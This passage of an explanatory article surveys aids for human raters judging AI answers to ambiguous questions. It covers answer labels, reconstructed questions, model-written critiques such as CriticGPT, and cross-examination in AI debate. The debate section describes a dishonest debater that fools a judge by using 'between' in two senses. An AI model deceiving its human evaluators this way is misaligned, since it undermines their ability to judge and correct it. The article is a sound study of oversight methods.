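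The explanations also made raters slightly too suspicious of right answers. Raters with matched phrases accepted right answers at nearly the same raw rate as unaided raters, but their acceptance was significantly lower once the researchers adjusted for differences between raters and between questions. They estimate that a typical rater facing a typical question caught about 42% of wrong answers without help and 49% with matched phrases, while acceptance of right answers fell from about 93% to 92%. On these figures the aid was worth having, but raters who had it still missed about half of the wrong answers.

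A link would probably help less with the student's question. It would join "Howl's Moving Castle" in the question to "Howl's Moving Castle" in the passage, which looks like a perfect match. In a sample of 100 links, the two phrases were identical in only 12, so raters used to looser matches might trust this one more than most. The word "film" elsewhere in the sentence would alert only raters who already have the novel in mind. A more useful link would give the type of thing as well as its name, as in "*Howl's Moving Castle* (2004 film)".

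The raters also saw better links than software could supply at the time, because the researchers wrote them by hand. For each wrong answer, they wrote the match that would have to hold for the answer to be right. Their own software, trained in 2020, found about 61% of the correct links when given the right answer, and about 68% of the links it proposed were correct. Current models should do much better, but the experiment doesn't show how raters would react to a link that is itself mistaken. The format also needs one sentence that contains the whole answer. About 77% of the suitable questions in the researchers' collection met that condition, but a research report would need separate links for many claims.

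### Stating the reading beside the answer

A label such as "the film" shows a rater directly which reading an answer took, whereas a link only implies it. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata trained a small Qwen model to write such labels. The model first reasons about what a request could mean, then lists up to five readings, each followed by its answer.

Few datasets record the readings of a question, so they trained the model using only lists of acceptable answers. During training, software pairs the model's answers with the acceptable ones as well as possible and adds up how similar the pairs are. The reward is that total divided by the number of acceptable answers if the question is ambiguous, or by the number of answers the model gave if it is unambiguous.

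For the student's question, the acceptable answers would be Diana Wynne Jones and Hayao Miyazaki. A response with only one of them would earn a reward of 1/2, and a response with both would earn 1. If the question had specified the novel, Jones alone would earn 1, and adding Miyazaki would cut the reward to 1/2. The reward therefore encourages the model to list alternatives when a question has several readings, but penalizes it for inventing them when it doesn't. The mix of training examples also affected the results. On ambiguous questions about a passage, the model covered every acceptable answer 61% of the time when ambiguous examples outnumbered the others three to one in training, compared with 15.5% with the original, mostly unambiguous mix.

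This reward depends only on the answers, so a model could attach the wrong label to a right answer without losing any reward. To find out how often the labels fitted, Saparina and Lapata took 172 pairs of readings and answers from 30 ambiguous questions about passages and 30 ambiguous database requests. Three people judged whether each reading was compatible with its answer, even if the answer was wrong. They judged the two compatible 90.0% of the time for the passages and 91.7% for the databases, and all three agreed on 81% of the passage pairs and 84% of the database pairs.

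Those figures show that the labels usually describe the answers correctly, but not that labels help raters catch more misreadings. The study had no group without labels, and nobody had to decide which reading the asker intended. Saparina and Lapata also say they did not study which format users prefer.

A rater who sees the wrong label, such as "the novel", above an answer might stop checking. But the label could also make the mistake easier to catch. "Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*" is true of the film, but adding "the novel" before the title makes the sentence false. The label limits the answer to one reading, which a rater can then check like any other factual claim.

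Vague labels don't show raters which reading an answer took. The trained model sometimes wrote "The question is ambiguous" instead of stating a reading, or paraphrased the request without settling what it meant. At other times, it stated a sensible reading but then answered about a different person.

Extra readings can also be a problem, because a rater who sees a far-fetched alternative might mark down a correct answer. On unambiguous questions about passages, only about 41% of the answers the trained model offered matched the acceptable one, roughly the same as before training. The figure was about 75% on unambiguous database requests, perhaps because software could check those answers exactly during training.

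Listing every reading of a question is much harder than labelling the one an answer took. When Saparina and Lapata asked GPT-5.4 to list readings of the ambiguous database requests, it found all of them for 16% of the requests at its highest reasoning setting. Their own model, which had trained on similar requests, did so for 74%. But a rater who knows what the asker meant doesn't need the complete list, just an accurate label for the reading the answer took.

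### Working back from the answer to the question

Some automatic measures of relevance run the task in reverse. A language model reads only the answer and writes one or more questions that it could be answering. Software then compares each of these with the original question, usually by turning every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarities:

(sim(q₁, q) + … + sim(qₙ, q)) / n

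Here *q* is the original question and q₁ to qₙ are the reconstructed ones. A low average suggests that the answer is about something else.

This works well when an answer has drifted to another topic. There is some evidence that people can do it too, since 94% of readers in the debate pretest identified the question from the answer alone, although they had only four very different topics to choose from. A misreading is harder to catch. From "Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*", a model would most naturally reconstruct "Who wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*?" Because the answer repeats the words of the question, the reconstruction would match the original exactly, and the misreading would get the highest possible score.

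A longer answer reveals more about which reading it took. The question reconstructed from a paragraph about Miyazaki's screenplay might be "Who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*?" Its similarity score would still be high, because it differs from the original question by only two words, but a rater who read both could see that one of them mentions a film. The evaluator should therefore show raters the reconstructed question as well as the score, so that they can see this difference.

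The tranexamic acid case would suit this method better. If a report is about bleeding in the lungs, the reconstructed question should mention the lungs. A rater comparing it with the full question, which mentions a tonsillectomy, would easily see the conflict. A rater who had only the shortened question would at least see that the asker never mentioned the lungs, so the report must rest on an assumption.

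False alarms are likely for very short and very long answers. The name "Diana Wynne Jones" can be a correct answer, but a model that sees only the name could reconstruct a question about any of her books. A thorough report that covers background, risks and alternatives could lead to several questions, most of them unlike the original. The model also shouldn't see the original question, because it may copy it.

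### Showing answers to rival readings

Lamm and colleagues proposed a future use of their explanations that would help with the student's question, though they did not test it. A system could return both names, each with its own links, so that a reader would see that one answer assumes the film and the other the novel.

The idea has some indirect support from the Moses experiments, in which reminding people how the two figures differed helped them catch errors. Showing raters two answers side by side could have the same effect, because they don't have to think of the other reading on their own.

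An ambiguity can be much easier to see in the answers than in the wording of the question. In an example from Saparina and Lapata, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and many people would notice just one meaning. The ambiguity is hard to miss if the rater sees two lists of films and only one contains a horror film that cost $5 million.

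It is hard to get answers that really differ by drawing more of them from the same model, because they tend to share a reading. When the small Qwen model answered ambiguous questions about passages in the ordinary way, one answer covered all the readings for 10.6% of the questions, five answers for 17.9% and ten answers for 18.7%. For database requests, even ten answers never covered all the readings. A model that writes its alternatives one after another has the earlier ones as input, which makes it easier to produce a different one.

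The trained model can still produce duplicate readings. For the request about horror films, four of its five supposed readings had the same meaning in slightly different code. Software can remove such duplicates by running the code and comparing the results. For ordinary questions, an evaluator could merge readings that lead to the same answer.

Rival answers shown as an aid should be short. Two names, each with a label, would show the ambiguity without leading raters to compare the answers' style.

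### Critiques written by a model

The evidence is stronger for critiques than for the other aids, because OpenAI tested them with people looking for known flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to point out faults in short answers to questions about a text. Paid labelers then had to list every fault they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw eight suggestions from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The suggestions were sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each would be.

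Some of the answers contained a flaw that another labeler had planted and described in advance. Labelers without suggestions found 27% of these flaws, and those with suggestions found 45%. The labelers who had planted the flaws also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from labelers without suggestions and 71% from those with suggestions.

Although the percentages were similar, labelers with suggestions wrote more invalid criticisms because they wrote more criticisms altogether. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per answer, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The average rating of model-written answers also fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

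None of these figures measures how often raters detect misreadings. The labelers sorted faults into missing information, inaccuracy, poor writing and "other", so an answer that misread its question could have gone into several of these groups. The people who planted flaws had instructions to contradict the text or leave out something important, but none to answer a different question.

One of the published examples does involve the meaning of a question. It asked what a man in a story died of, and the answer was "Suicide." The model's critique was that the question "asks what rather than how". The labeler marked the critique as unhelpful, and the model had given it a low score, which would have put it near the bottom of a sorted list. The objection may have been weak, but a rater who shares the answer's reading would also see a valid objection of this kind as a quibble.

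It is also easier to help raters find faults than to help them choose between answers, which is their task in most preference studies. Saunders and colleagues first tested their critiques on comparisons, measuring accuracy against the combined judgement of five unaided people. Critiques written by people improved a single rater's accuracy, but the model's critiques made a difference too small to distinguish from chance. That standard would work poorly for misreadings, because if all five people had overlooked the novel, a rater who noticed it with the critique's help would have been marked wrong.

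Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated critiques of that code, and their ratings were used to train CriticGPT to look for real bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

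The critic also reported more bugs that did not exist and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews included more invented bugs, though fewer than the critic's own. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but raised more false alarms, and they could adjust the length to balance the two. They did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

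The inserted bugs were presumably not misreadings, since the contractors edited code that already attempted the right task. The most relevant result comes from ordinary chatbot answers, most of which did not involve code. The researchers ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called flawless. If the critic objected, another person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

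The fourfold difference overstates how much the critiques helped people see. The 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, which were probably worse than average, while the 6% covers supposedly flawless answers in general. Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating because the critic sounded convincing. The other 76% of objections did not substantially lower the rating, so a developer who acted on every objection would mark down many good answers. McAleese and colleagues do not break the faults down by type, so it is unclear whether the 24% includes misread questions.

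Both critics are much weaker than current models, which would probably find more faults and invent fewer. Even a better model can't tell from "Who wrote Howl's Moving Castle?" that the student means the novel. It could point out that the answer is about the film and that the question may not be, which would be enough for a rater who knows the student's purpose. But the evaluator would have to ask the critic about the reading directly, because a critic trained to find bugs or missing facts looks for those instead.

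### Cross-examination in debate

In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. They found that a dishonest debater could win by using a word in two senses.

Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater splits the claim into two parts, three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater answers a challenge to the first part by listing 2, 3 and 5, and a challenge to the second by listing 5 and 7. Each answer is correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but the total counts 5 twice. An opponent could spot the trick here and ask what "between" means, but no one could clear up every ambiguous word in a long argument.

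The researchers' remedy was *cross-examination*. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from before the challenge and quote its reply to the judge. For example, the debater can ask the copy whether 5 belongs to the first range, the second or both. The copy has no information about which challenge will follow, so it can't tailor its definition to that challenge.

An evaluator could use the same technique without a debate by giving a fresh copy of the chatbot the student's question and the original answer, then asking whether the title refers to the novel or the film. The copy must not have seen the student's explanation that the essay is about the novel, since it might then adjust its reply. As a further check, the evaluator could ask several copies. If some say the novel and others say the film, the original answer is probably ambiguous.

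The prime-number example shows why cross-examination should help judges catch an ambiguity, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The debater in the example also shifts between meanings to win, whereas a chatbot that misreads a question usually keeps to one meaning. Cross-examination would reveal that meaning, but not whether the asker intended it.

Another change to the debate rules bears on that second problem. The researchers had judges decide which answer was better, not which was true, because truth can depend on how people define the terms. A judge who asks which answer is better for the student has a reason to reject "Hayao Miyazaki", provided they know about the essay.

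Defining the terms clearly does not make debate reliable in general. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters, and in *Debate update* they describe how a dishonest debater can still present an argument so long and complex that neither side can find the flaw. Most misreadings are simpler, and a single question about the key term can expose them.

### When the helper makes the same mistake

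If a helper has only the question's wording, it may settle on the same reading as the answer. It will then take the title to mean the film, correctly label the answer as being about the film, and find nothing to criticise. The label would still help a rater who knows about the novel, but a critique that raises no objection could make the rater more confident in an answer to the wrong reading. The surest protection is to give the helper the asker's statement of what they meant. Using a helper from another developer is a weaker safeguard, since models from different developers often favour the same reading.

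A shared helper can also make raters' mistakes more alike, so a majority vote corrects fewer of them. McAleese and colleagues similarly worry that critics could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones that damage training.

A helper might also make up a reading after the fact. Lamm and colleagues call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the system actually reached its answer, and they acknowledge that their own software didn't guarantee this. An invented explanation is useless to a developer who wants to find out why a model misreads questions, but a rater only needs the label to match the answer. The label "film" is good enough if the answer is about the film, whether or not that reading led the model to the name it gave. The people who checked Saparina and Lapata's labels tested for this weaker property, which a rater can also check.

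Raters may also defer to the helper, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment with linked phrases, raters accepted fewer answers as the explanations became more detailed, which suggests that they did not simply trust an answer because it came with an explanation. In the summary experiment, labelers edited only 15% of the suggestions they adopted, yet their criticisms were almost as likely to be valid as those of people working alone. Contractors who reviewed code often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments.

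Those contractors deleted the critic's comments more often than they added their own. For misreadings, an objection the critic misses matters more than a few false alarms, because a rater can reject a bad objection but may not think to add a missing one. An evaluator could reduce the risk by having raters write down, before they see any help, what the question means and which reading the answer took. If the helper then doesn't mention the novel, the raters still have their own notes.
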